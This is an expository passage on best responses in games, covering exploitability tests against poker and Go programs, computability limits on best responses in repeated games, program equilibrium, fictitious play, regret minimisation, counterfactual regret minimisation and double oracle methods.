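Suppose the pot is 100 and there is nothing to call. The program would win 40 per cent of showdowns if it checked, so checking is worth 40. If it bets 100, the opponent folds 60 per cent of the time. The hands that stay in are stronger, so the program beats them only 25 per cent of the time. The bet is worth 0.6(100) + 0.4(0.25 × 200 − 0.75 × 100) = 50, so the program bets.

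Lisý and Bowling tested local best response against four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. It won more than 3 big blinds per hand from each of them, whereas a program that folded every hand would have lost only 0.75. Matches among the top three programs of 2016 had been decided by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Local best response needed only a few standard bet sizes to expose the weakness, so most of it came from the programs treating similar hands as identical.

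Local best response is quick, but it is greedy because it looks only a short way ahead. Against an opponent who always calls, a best response waits for all the public cards and goes all in if it is ahead. With 200 big blinds at stake, this wins about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response goes all in as soon as its chance of winning passes one half, and wins only 34. When Lisý and Bowling made it check or call through the first two betting rounds, it won 49.

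Researchers still use the method with that restriction. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) reports that it took about 12 hours of processor time per saved version of an agent, compared with about 120 hours for playing matches against Slumbot, a strong poker program.

### Learning the search

Local best response relies on a guess about how a poker hand will continue, which is no help in Go. Timbers and colleagues replaced the guess with a neural network and the one-step look-ahead with a deeper search. At each decision, their program works as follows:

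1. It uses Bayes' rule and the opponent's policy to calculate the probability of each possible hidden state, and samples one.
2. It plays forward from there. The opponent's moves come from its policy. For its own moves, the program favours actions that have done well so far, and actions that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.
3. When it reaches a position that is new to the search, it stops and takes the network's estimate of the result. If the game has ended, it uses the actual payoff.
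4. It adds the result to the running averages for the information states it passed through, and repeats the process, typically hundreds of times.
5. It chooses an action according to how often the search tried each one.

After many games, training adjusts the network to predict the final results and the search's choices. A better network improves the search, which then produces better training data.

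Timbers and colleagues checked the method by running it on opponents whose exact NashConv was known. The table gives their 2022 results for limit hold'em, in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Opponent | Exact NashConv | Learned search | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,330 | 2,270 | 2,310 |
| Plays at random | 8,800 | 7,960 | 5,690 |

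Local best response wins slightly more than the learned search against a player who always calls, because it assumes everyone will call. The learned search wins far more against random play. It also reached 98 per cent of the exact best-response value against a random opponent in Leduc poker, and at least 94.9 per cent against near-equilibrium policies in seven small games.

A random player is easy to exploit, however, and the learned search did less well against Slumbot. It played a reconstruction of the 2016 program that Lisý and Bowling had tested. The figures below are winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

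| Method | Bets allowed | Rounds with free choice | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local best response | none (fold or call) | all | 522 |
| Local best response | 56 sizes | all | 763 |
| Local best response | 56 sizes | last two | 3,763 |
| Local best response | size of the pot, all in | last two | 4,020 |
| Learned search | size of the pot, all in | all | 1,259 |

The learned search beat the simpler method, local best response, when both could choose freely in every round. But when local best response followed a rule from poker knowledge, to wait until the third round, it won up to 4,020 without any training. That was more than three times as much as the learned search won. Learning has the advantage of also working in games where nobody knows such a rule.

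Learning a best response takes a lot of computation, however. In Leduc poker, calculating an exact best response takes 30 microseconds, while learning one takes 150 seconds, five million times as long. The 2022 experiments used roughly 128 specialised chips to play the games and four more to train the network. The method also needs the opponent's policy, or a learned imitation of it, and a list of possible hidden states that fits in memory. There is no reason to use it where the exact calculation is feasible.

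### What a successful or failed search proves

A real opponent could play any strategy that a search finds, and no such strategy can earn more than the best response. The amount a trained opponent wins on average over both seats is therefore a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. A successful search proves that a weakness exists, but a search may fail simply because it was poor.

Lisý and Bowling found a clear case of this with one of their programs, which distinguished every hand but considered only a few bet sizes. Local best response lost 536 per hand against it when using the same bet sizes, but an exact best response with those sizes won 90, so the loss did not show that the program was safe. When local best response could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403.

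Timbers and colleagues had a similar failure in chess. They tested saved versions of an agent modelled on AlphaZero, a program that learns board games through self-play and search. The learned opponent beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps, but none of the versions saved after 100,000 steps or more. They attribute this to the opponent never winning a game against the later versions, which left it no successes to learn from. The agent was not especially strong, since even with search it could beat the chess program Stockfish only up to level 5. The result is therefore better evidence that the search for a best response was weak than that the agent was safe.

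In Go, the 2022 experiments avoided this problem by starting with an easier opponent. The AlphaZero-style agent normally searched 800 positions before each move. An opponent trained directly against two versions of this agent won about 20 per cent of games against one and 40 per cent against the other. Timbers and colleagues then trained the opponent against an agent limited to searching one position, and raised the limit in stages to 800. It then won around 90 per cent of games. The agents had not become any weaker, so the first figures had badly understated how exploitable they were. The gap between 20 and 40 per cent was therefore weak evidence that one version was safer than the other.

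An earlier Go experiment shows why the choice of payoff matters. An AlphaZero-style agent that won every game against two established Go programs lost to a learned opponent that exploited the scoring at the end of the game. The opponent kept playing until the board was almost full, and then both sides passed. Human players would have removed the opponent's dead stones and given the agent the win, but the computer's scoring rule left the stones on the board and counted the game as a loss for the agent. The agent predicted a win until the end, probably because it had met such boards only early in its training. It lost under the rule it trained on, though someone who cares about human Go would hardly call this a defeat. Early attacks on KataGo, a stronger Go program, led to a similar dispute over what counts as a loss.

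Searching for a best response in more varied ways makes the lower bound more informative. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a study of systems with thousands of agents, trains three responders by different methods and keeps the strongest. If researchers choose the strongest by its measured scores, they should measure it again in new games, because luck may have raised those scores and a bound based on them could exceed the true one.

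Trends over training need the same caution. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained responders against successive versions of Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The responders won about 1.0 per round from an early version and about 0.25 from later ones. Solly may have become less exploitable, or its weaknesses may have become harder to find. It is still useful to know how hard a weakness is to find. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues compared a player who always folds with a half-finished equilibrium strategy. The two were almost equally exploitable, but the learned search took longer to exploit the second.

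### Training a strategy and its best responder together

A best responder can also help to improve the strategy it exploits. One way is to train both at once, updating the strategy to lower its exploitability and the responder to raise it. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2025) shows how this can fail in a game where one player picks a number x, the other picks y, and their payoffs are xy and −xy. The only equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If each player moves in the direction that improves its own payoff, x changes in proportion to y, and y in proportion to −x. With continuous updates, the pair circles around zero forever. With steps of size η, it spirals outwards, since each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η².

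The trouble is that the best reply to a positive x is a large negative y, and the best reply to a negative x is the opposite. A single responder has to relearn its answer every time x changes sign. Martin and Sandholm propose two ways to avoid this:

- **A best-response function.** A neural network takes all the players' current strategies as input and produces a reply for each player. It can store different replies to different strategies, so it does not have to forget one to learn another.
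- **A set of candidate replies.** Each player has ten of them. The strategy trains against whichever reply currently does best. All ten keep learning, with more weight on the better ones, because a reply that never came first would otherwise never improve.

They compared both methods with other gradient-based algorithms, running each 64 times per game. The new methods converged fastest in small games such as Kuhn poker and rock-paper-scissors. In a three-player version of matching pennies, they converged while the other algorithms diverged. The researchers left out specialised algorithms for games with finitely many actions, which may do better in those games, because they wanted a method that also works when actions are continuous quantities such as positions or prices.

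During this training, the strategy lowers only an estimate of its exploitability, which is again a lower bound. The strategy can therefore improve its score by shifting to play that the responder counters poorly, without becoming less exploitable. An exact calculation can detect this in Kuhn poker. In a large game, the natural check is to freeze the finished strategy and train a new responder against it from scratch.

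## Opponents to which no best response can be computed

In a finite game with known rules, a best response always exists, and the only difficulty is the amount of computation needed to find it. In an infinitely repeated game, an opponent can follow a short program and yet every program that plays against it earns less than the best possible payoff.

The main example here is the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player sees all earlier moves and wants the highest long-run average payoff. Staying silent is called cooperating, and confessing is called defecting. The payoffs, taken from Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* (1994), are 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player.

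### Small machines

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its next action, and the other player's action determines which state comes next. *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium* (Chen, 2010) gives the example of grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for ever. Grim trigger needs two states, as does tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

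A player who knows the automaton faces a Markov decision process whose states are the automaton's states. Nothing in it is random, so the player can do no better than to steer the automaton into a cycle of states and stay there. As Chen notes, a best response earns the average payoff of the best cycle that the player can reach from the starting state. Tit for tat has three simple cycles:

| Player's behaviour | Payoffs in the cycle | Average |
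|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| Defects and cooperates in turn | 4, 0 | 2 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |

Always cooperating is a best response to tit for tat. In general, an automaton has a best response that depends only on the automaton's current state, so another automaton of the same size can play that response.

The method also works when the opponent randomises but remembers only the last few rounds. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, analyse an opponent that cooperates with probability 0.9 after mutual cooperation, 0.5 if it alone cooperated, 0.2 if only the player did, and 0.1 after mutual defection. A lone defector gets a payoff of 5. The player's best response is to always cooperate, which earns 2 per round, compared with about 1.67 for always defecting. The opponent then earns 3.67 per round, so a player's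 best response can still earn it much less than its opponent gets.

Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, showed that computing a best response to automata takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed but is hard otherwise. A player has to track the states of all its opponents together, and ten opponents with ten states each have ten billion combinations. Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, proved that the problem is also hard in general against a single opponent that draws its automaton at random, but takes polynomial time when the number of automata it might draw is known in advance.

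Playing well against an unknown automaton is harder still. Fortnow and Whang describe one that defects until the player enters a password, a particular sequence of moves. It then cooperates for as long as the player defects, so the player earns 4 per round. Someone who can read the automaton's design can easily calculate a best response, but a player who doesn't know the design has to find the password. With 21 states, the password can be 20 moves long. For any strategy, some password of that length takes more than 2²⁰ rounds (about a million) to enter, and until then the player earns at most 1 per round.

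For matching pennies, by contrast, Fortnow and Whang give an efficient strategy that learns to beat any automaton in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the automaton's size. A player who correctly predicts the opponent's next move wins the round whatever that move is, so the opponent cannot withhold the reward.

Limited memory can also change which strategies are in equilibrium. If the Prisoner's Dilemma lasts a known number of rounds n, a player facing grim trigger gains by defecting in the last round, but must count to n to do so. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, reports a result by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis that constant defection is the only equilibrium between automata with at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ states each. If at least one of them is sufficiently smaller, there are equilibria in which both players' average payoff is close to 3.

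### Opponents that can be any program

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and a strategy is computable if some Turing machine can play it. Some computable strategies have no best response. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) constructs an opponent that rewards waiting. In a version for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent defects until the player first cooperates, in round t. After that it defects only once in every t + 1 rounds, so a player who defects from then on averages (4t + 1)/(t + 1), which is 2.5 for t = 1 and 3.97 for t = 99. This average keeps increasing with t, but a player who never cooperates averages only 1.

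In 1994, Vicki Knoblauch proved that a computable strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can have a best response that no program can play. Her proof relies on a problem that no program can solve. Suppose all programs are numbered, and program t is run with the number t as its input. It may output 0, output something else, or never stop. The problem is to tell the first two cases apart for every t, with either answer allowed if program t never stops. Suppose a program could do this, always outputting 1 in the first case, 0 in the second, and either 1 or 0 in the third. This program would have a number too, say k. Given k as input, it would have to output 1 if it outputs 0, and 0 if it outputs 1. This is a contradiction, so no such program exists.

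We can build this question into an opponent for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

1. The opponent starts by cooperating in every round.
2. Rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are tests. In round 2ᵗ, the player's move counts as an answer about program t. Cooperating means "zero" and defecting means "not zero".
3. Before each move, the opponent runs the programs from all earlier tests, for as many steps as there have been rounds. If one of them has stopped with an output that contradicts the player's answer, the opponent defects for ever.

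A player who gave only correct answers and defected in all the other rounds would average 4, because the tests become too rare to affect the average. No strategy can average more, so this one is a best response. But any program must eventually give a wrong answer, since otherwise we could use it to settle the question for every t. The opponent eventually detects the mistake, so the program's long-run average is at most 1. The opponent is computable because it doesn't need to compute the right answer when it sets a test, only to detect a wrong one later.

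This opponent never forgives, so one early mistake is enough to ruin a player. Fortnow and Whang constructed an opponent that lacks this feature and whose running time is polynomial in the number of rounds. It plays in phases, each about as long as all the earlier ones together. In each phase it tests the guess that the player is program i and took exactly k steps to choose its move in a certain earlier round. It runs program i for k steps on the history up to that round. If the program halts at exactly step k and outputs the move the player made in that round, the opponent defects for the whole phase. Otherwise it cooperates.

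If the player really is program i, infinitely many of these guesses are right. At the end of each phase in which the guess is right, the player has earned at most 1 in about half of all rounds so far and at most 4 in the others, so its average is at most 2.5. A player could earn 4 by doing the opposite of what program i would do in each round that the opponent checks, for every i. No program can do this, because it is itself one of these programs and would at some point have to do the opposite of what it does. Every program therefore falls at least 1.5 short of the best response, however long it has had to learn.

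These results concern long-run average payoffs. In discounted games, each round counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, showed that computable strategies without computable best responses also exist in a large class of these games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. But a player can get as close as it likes to the best possible payoff by simulating a computable opponent for enough rounds, trying every sequence of its own moves, and ignoring later rounds. If each round counts for 90 per cent of the one before, everything after round 50 adds at most about 0.02 to a discounted average that lies between 0 and 4.

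For average payoffs, Dargaj and Simonsen found exactly which games have this problem. A player's minmax payoff, as they define it, is the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold the player by choosing a single action, if the player knows that action and responds as well as possible. Some computable strategy of the opponent has a best response but no computable one exactly when the highest payoff that the player can get anywhere in the table is greater than this minmax payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the two numbers are 4 and 1, so the problem arises. In rock-paper-scissors they are both 1, because every action loses to some other action. A player who knows the opponent's program can simulate its next move and win every round. (The minmax payoff is 1 here and not the game value of 0 because neither player randomises. Dargaj and Simonsen leave the case of mixed strategies open.)

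The condition is stricter if the two strategies must also form a Nash equilibrium. The player must then have at least two actions, and some equilibrium of the repeated game must give it more than its minmax payoff. Dargaj and Simonsen show that this holds in the stag hunt, where two hunters can get 3 each by cooperating but only 1 by hunting alone. It fails in the game Deadlock, where no equilibrium gives a player more than its minmax payoff of 2.

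The theorems rule out a general method that takes any program as input and returns a program that is a best response to it. They do not make any particular real program impossible to exploit. A real computer has finite memory, so it is technically a finite automaton and has a computable best response. This helps little in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory can be in 2⁸¹⁹² different states.

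### Players who predict each other

So far one player's strategy has been fixed while the other player responds to it. If both players respond, each has to predict an opponent who acts on predictions about them. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives a condition under which both players learn to do this. Each player starts with probabilities for the strategies the other might be using, plays a best response to those beliefs, and updates them by Bayes' rule. The condition is that each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other player really uses. Kalai and Lehrer prove that both players then eventually predict the future course of the game accurately and play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

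The grain of truth requirement is hard to meet. Suppose two players of repeated matching pennies each consider every strategy that a program of up to 1,000 lines can play. A best response to such a belief must use predictions about all those programs, which tends to take more than 1,000 lines. Each player then uses a strategy that the other has ruled out. Raising the limit also lengthens the best response.

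*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) proves a theorem about this difficulty. For any pure strategy s that player 1 might use in matching pennies, player 2 has a strategy s′ that predicts each move of s and wins every round. If s is a best response to player 1's beliefs, those beliefs must all but exclude s′, since a player who could learn to predict s′ would stop losing to it. But s′ is hardly more complicated than s, so any reasonably even-handed class of strategies that contains s will also contain s′, and player 1 then cannot learn to predict every strategy in the class. Randomising does not help, because if a mixed strategy is a best response, so is every pure strategy that it mixes.

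The theorem also covers rock-paper-scissors, and many other games if the players are impatient enough. It does not show that learning must fail, or even that it is likely to. Players can still learn if their initial beliefs favour the right strategies, but then those beliefs already contain much of the equilibrium that learning was supposed to explain.

Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), describe games in which perfectly rational players who do not know each other's payoffs cannot learn to predict each other, even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. When one player's prediction changes, its best response changes too. The opponent may notice and alter its own behaviour, which makes the prediction wrong. The predicted probabilities are then far from the true ones in a positive fraction of all rounds.

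In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein avoided the circularity by using an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions such as "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than ½?", even if the program consults the oracle itself. Consider a program that asks this question about itself and outputs 1 only if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would be wrong too. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the number in the question. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and the answers are consistent.

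Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem, and give a complete solution in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They consider all the strategies that a program can play with the help of a reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy and a best response to every reasonable set of beliefs about the class, so players who choose from it can have a grain of truth about each other. In a known repeated game, such players come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium. In an unknown game, they do so if they use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting for a while as if it were true.

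However, no program can play these strategies exactly. They are only limit-computable: a program can produce a series of guesses that settles on the right answer, but in general it cannot tell when it has settled. For example, a program can guess whether another program ever stops by answering no and changing to yes if it does. Wyeth and colleagues point out that approximations can come arbitrarily close, but a player with a deadline would not know how close its current guess was. The players must also share one oracle, which selects a single consistent set of predictions for all of them and so does some of the coordinating they would otherwise have to do themselves.

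*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends this approach to agents that are part of the world they predict. Its agents predict their own actions along with everything else, using a model that can make consistent predictions about worlds containing other agents with the same model. The paper defines new kinds of equilibrium for these agents, because an agent that predicts its own actions can learn about similar agents from how it acts.

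### Players that read each other's code

If players can read each other's programs before they act, a best response can depend on whether we hold fixed the opponent's program or its action. A fixed program can still act differently against different programs. Chen credits Howard, Tennenholtz and Fortnow with using such self-reference to obtain new equilibria.

In Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 version, called program equilibrium, each player submits a program that receives the text of both programs and then chooses an action in a single round of the game. One such program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate and get 3. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1, so the program is a best response to itself. Defecting is still better against any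 fixed action, but neither player can switch to defecting without changing the text that the other program reads.

The arrangement breaks easily, because an extra space or a renamed variable makes two programs different, and both then defect. Two people who had the same idea but wrote their programs separately would almost certainly get 1 each.

Later researchers made programs respond to what the other program does rather than how it is written. In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues studied a program that cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even if their texts differ. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic by which a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate.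 If S were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and S would be true. The programs can prove this conditional statement, so by Löb's theorem they can prove S. The search for a proof may never end, but Andrew Critch later proved a version of the result for programs with limited time.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler program in 2019. With a small probability ε it cooperates at once. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it, and copies the result. Two such programs simulate each other in a nested chain, but each level has a chance ε of ending the chain, so it stops after 1/ε levels on average. Suppose the other player's program cooperates with probability p against this one. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability q = ε + (1 − ε)p, and the other player's expected payoff is

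1 + 3q − p = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

If ε is below 2/3, this is highest at p = 1, so cooperating is the best response. A program that always defects gets only 1 + 3ε.

Neither repair removes the other equilibria. Two programs that always defect are also best responses to each other, so reading code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The program that searches for proofs is not always a best response. When it plays a program that cooperates with everyone, it cooperates and gets 3, although it would get 4 by defecting.

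### Playing against a copy

Suppose a deterministic program plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself that receives the same inputs. The program has this information but cannot influence the copy. Philosophers and game theorists disagree about what it should do.

The ordinary best-response argument favours defecting, because the copy's action does not depend causally on the player's and defecting earns 1 more whatever the copy does. On this view, a player who cooperates in order to have a cooperative copy mistakes evidence of the copy's action for influence over it. The philosopher David Lewis defended this position in 1979, treating the dilemma as a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to act on what a choice reveals or only on what it causes.

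The case for cooperating is that identical deterministic programs give identical outputs on identical inputs, so two of the four cells in the table cannot occur, including the one with the payoff of 4. The player gets 3 if both programs cooperate and 1 if both defect. Douglas Hofstadter argued similarly in 1983 that players who know they reason alike should cooperate.

Defenders of defection can reply that every decision involves imagining options that the player will not take, and that the copy's action should stay fixed while we imagine them. It can stay fixed if the player is choosing one physical action, and then defection wins. But if the player is choosing the output of a program that runs in two places, changing one action changes both. The two sides agree that someone who writes the program before anyone copies it should make it cooperate, because the writer's choice causes both actions.

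Learning by trial and error can lead to either cooperation or defection, depending on how the copies randomise. If both copies always make the same move, even when they experiment, the learner gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it learns to cooperate. If they experiment independently, defecting yields 1 more on average however likely the other copy is to cooperate, which pushes the learner towards defection.

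Most opponents are at best imperfect copies. Suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability r, whichever choice that is. For a player who treats its own choice as evidence, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth r + 4(1 − r) = 4 − 3r, so cooperating is better only if r is above 2/3. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that if an agent's initial beliefs favour simpler worlds, its policy always carries some information about its environment, because a world that contains similar agents has a shorter description. But the theorem guarantees only that the amount of information is above zero, and in this game defecting would still be better if the resemblance were weak.

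## Reaching an equilibrium by repeated best responses

One way to look for a Nash equilibrium is to start with any strategies and let the players take turns switching to a best response. Game theorists call this best-response dynamics. If the process stops, no player can gain by switching, so it has reached an equilibrium.

In matching pennies, repeated best responses never stop changing, just as independent learners can cycle there. If both players start with heads, player 2 switches to tails and player 1 switches to match. Player 2 then goes back to heads, and player 1 matches again. These four switches return the players to where they started.

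### Potential games

Best-response dynamics must stop in a potential game. In such a game, some function Φ of all the players' actions changes by exactly as much as the payoff of whichever player switches:

uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

A player switches only to raise its own payoff, so every switch also raises the potential Φ. The players can never return to an earlier combination of actions, where Φ was lower, and a finite game has only finitely many combinations. The process therefore ends at an equilibrium in pure strategies.

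Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that games of sharing roads or other resources have a potential, as long as the payoff from using a resource depends only on how many players use it. Suppose four drivers choose between two roads. Road A takes 10k minutes when k drivers use it, and road B always takes 25 minutes. The potential is then −(10 + 20 + … + 10k) − 25(4 − k).

| Drivers on A | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Potential |
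|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 25 | −100 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | −85 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | −80 |

If everyone starts on road A, one driver saves 15 minutes by moving to B, which raises the potential by 15. A second driver then saves 5 minutes by doing the same, which raises it by 5. After that nobody moves, because a driver who went back to A would be the third car there and take 30 minutes.

The potential Φ can be high even when the players do badly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, confessing raises a suspect's payoff by 9 whatever the other does, so Φ can be 9 times the number of suspects who confess. Repeated best responses raise Φ to its maximum, where both confess, although both would do better if both stayed silent.

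The players must also switch one at a time. In Nash's game with payoffs of 1 for matching choices and −10 otherwise, two players who start with different options and respond simultaneously will swap options forever. Even with one switch at a time, the process can be slow. Alex Fabrikant, Christos Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar showed in 2004 that in some resource-sharing games the number of switches grows exponentially with the size of the game.

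### Fictitious play

In 1951 George Brown proposed that players should respond to the whole history of play and not just to the latest move. His method, fictitious play, works as follows:

1. Each player picks any action for the first round.
2. Before each later round, each player counts how often the opponent has used each action, and treats these frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy.
3. Both players simultaneously play a pure best response to the frequencies they have counted.
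4. After the last round, each player's own frequencies are the method's output. They form the player's average strategy.

In matching pennies, the players still cycle, but their average play converges. If both start with heads and repeat their last action whenever two actions tie, player 1 plays heads for 3 rounds, tails for 10, heads for 18 and tails for 26. Each run is seven or eight rounds longer than the one before, so it makes up a shrinking share of the history. Player 1's share of heads is 23 per cent after 13 rounds, 68 per cent after 31 and 37 per cent after 57, and it continues to approach one half.

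Julia Robinson proved in the same year that this happens in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Each action has a running total of what it would have earned against the opponent's actual moves. After t rounds, a player's highest total is t times what a best response earns against the opponent's average strategy. In a zero-sum game, the two players' highest totals therefore add up to t times the NashConv of the average strategies. Robinson had to show that this sum grows more slowly than t.

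She divided the game into long blocks of rounds and used induction on the number of actions. If both players use all their actions during a block, each action was a best response at some point in it. No total can have changed much since then, so each player's totals must be close together at the end of the block. If we average each player's totals, weighted by how often that player has used each action, the two averages cancel because the game is zero-sum. Each player's highest total is close to its average, so the two highest totals nearly cancel too, however long the game has lasted. If some action goes unused during a block, the players have spent that block in a smaller game without it, and by induction the sum of their highest totals has hardly grown. In both cases, NashConv shrinks to zero.

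The guarantee is weak, however. When the players have m and n actions, Robinson's argument bounds NashConv after t rounds by a multiple of t^(−1/(m+n−2)). If each player has ten actions, halving the bound takes 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) times as many rounds. Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan showed in 2014 that convergence can be almost this slow if an adversary breaks the ties.

Outside zero-sum games, even slow convergence can fail. Lloyd Shapley gave this example in 1964:

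| | Player 2: X | Player 2: Y | Player 2: Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: X** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1: Y** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Z** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

If both players start with X, player 2 moves to Z and player 1 eventually follows. Player 2 then moves to Y, player 1 follows, and the cycle continues. The runs of unchanged play grow exponentially, so the latest run always makes up a substantial share of the history. The averages therefore keep swinging and never approach the only equilibrium, which is to play each action a third of the time. The players still earn more in total than the 2/3 they would share at the equilibrium, because one of them earns 1 in every round.

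### Minimising regret

Fictitious play is predictable. In matching pennies, an opponent who knows the method can win every round, although one of the player's two actions, played throughout, would have earned at least 0 on average. Regret measures this kind of shortfall. It is the difference between what the best single action would have earned against the opponents' actual play and what the player did earn. As an average over T rounds, it is

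Rᵢ = max over a of (1/T) Σₜ uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢᵗ) − (1/T) Σₜ uᵢ(sᵗ),

where sᵗ is the list of strategies in round t.

A player can keep its regret low by randomising. In regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, the player keeps a running total for each action of how much more that action would have earned than the one it played. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. Suppose a player plays rock in the first round and loses to paper. Paper would have earned 1 more and scissors 2 more, so the player next plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. With n actions and payoffs that span a range D, average regret after T rounds is at most D√(n/T), whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, this bound is about 0.035 after 10,000 rounds.

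If both players in a zero-sum game have low regret, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium. To see why, write s̄₁ and s̄₂ for those averages and add the two regrets. The payoffs that the players actually earned cancel, which leaves

R₁ + R₂ = max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, s̄₂) + max over s₂ of u₂(s̄₁, s₂) = NashConv(s̄₁, s̄₂).

After 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, then, the average strategies have a NashConv of at most 0.07.

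In other games the earned payoffs don't cancel, and low regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of actions, one per player, such that no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action while the others follow the distribution. If all players have low regret, picking a past round at random and repeating everyone's actions from it gives an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

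Such an equilibrium can depend on coordination that is lost when each player independently uses their average strategy. If the players in Nash's matching game both choose the first option in 70 per cent of rounds and both choose the second in the rest, they earn 1 every time and have no regret, since always choosing the first option would have earned 0.7 − 3 = −2.3. But if each player independently chooses the first option with probability 0.7, they often mismatch and earn −3.62 on average. Either player could then gain 1.32 by always choosing the first option, so the average strategies are not an equilibrium. Regret is also calculated with the opponents' past moves held fixed, so keeping it low does not stop an opponent from steering what the player learns.

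A sequential game usually has too many complete plans to track a regret for each. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, instead tracks a regret for each action at each information state. It adds up how much more the player would have earned by taking that action, weighting each possible history by the probability that chance and the opponent would produce it. The backward calculation of a best response uses the same weights. The player applies regret matching separately at each information state. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its information states, so driving those to zero leads to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall.

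In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues used a faster version, which resets negative totals to zero, to compute the strategy of the limit hold'em program Cepheus. The calculation took 68 days on 4,800 processor cores. They called the game "essentially solved" because Cepheus's exploitability is so low that someone who played a best response for 12 hours a day over 70 years still could not be statistically confident of being ahead.

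### Double oracle and PSRO

Counterfactual regret minimisation needs an entry for every information state, which rules it out in very large games unless designers simplify them first. Another approach is to work with a few complete strategies and add more as needed. The double oracle algorithm, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published in 2003, does this for two-player zero-sum games:

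1. Give each player a small set of pure strategies.
2. Find an equilibrium of the restricted game, in which the players may use only these sets.
3. For each player, calculate a best response to the opponent's equilibrium strategy, choosing from all the strategies in the full game.
4. If neither player gains from its best response, stop. Otherwise add the best responses to the sets and return to step 2.

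When the algorithm stops, no player can gain by switching to any strategy in the full game, so the restricted equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. The algorithm must eventually stop because each round adds at least one new strategy and there are only finitely many.

Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors start with only rock:

| Allowed strategies | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Best response | NashConv |
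|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 2 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 2 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Each a third of the time | No gain | 0 |

Adding paper does not reduce NashConv, because the players switch from rock to paper and each could then gain 1 by playing scissors. But the algorithm keeps rock in the set, so once scissors is added, the players can mix all three strategies. Best-response dynamics would keep cycling because it discards old strategies.

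Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, replace the exact calculations with learning and simulation. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, set out the method for any number of players:

1. Give each player one or more starting policies, and estimate the payoffs of every combination by playing games.
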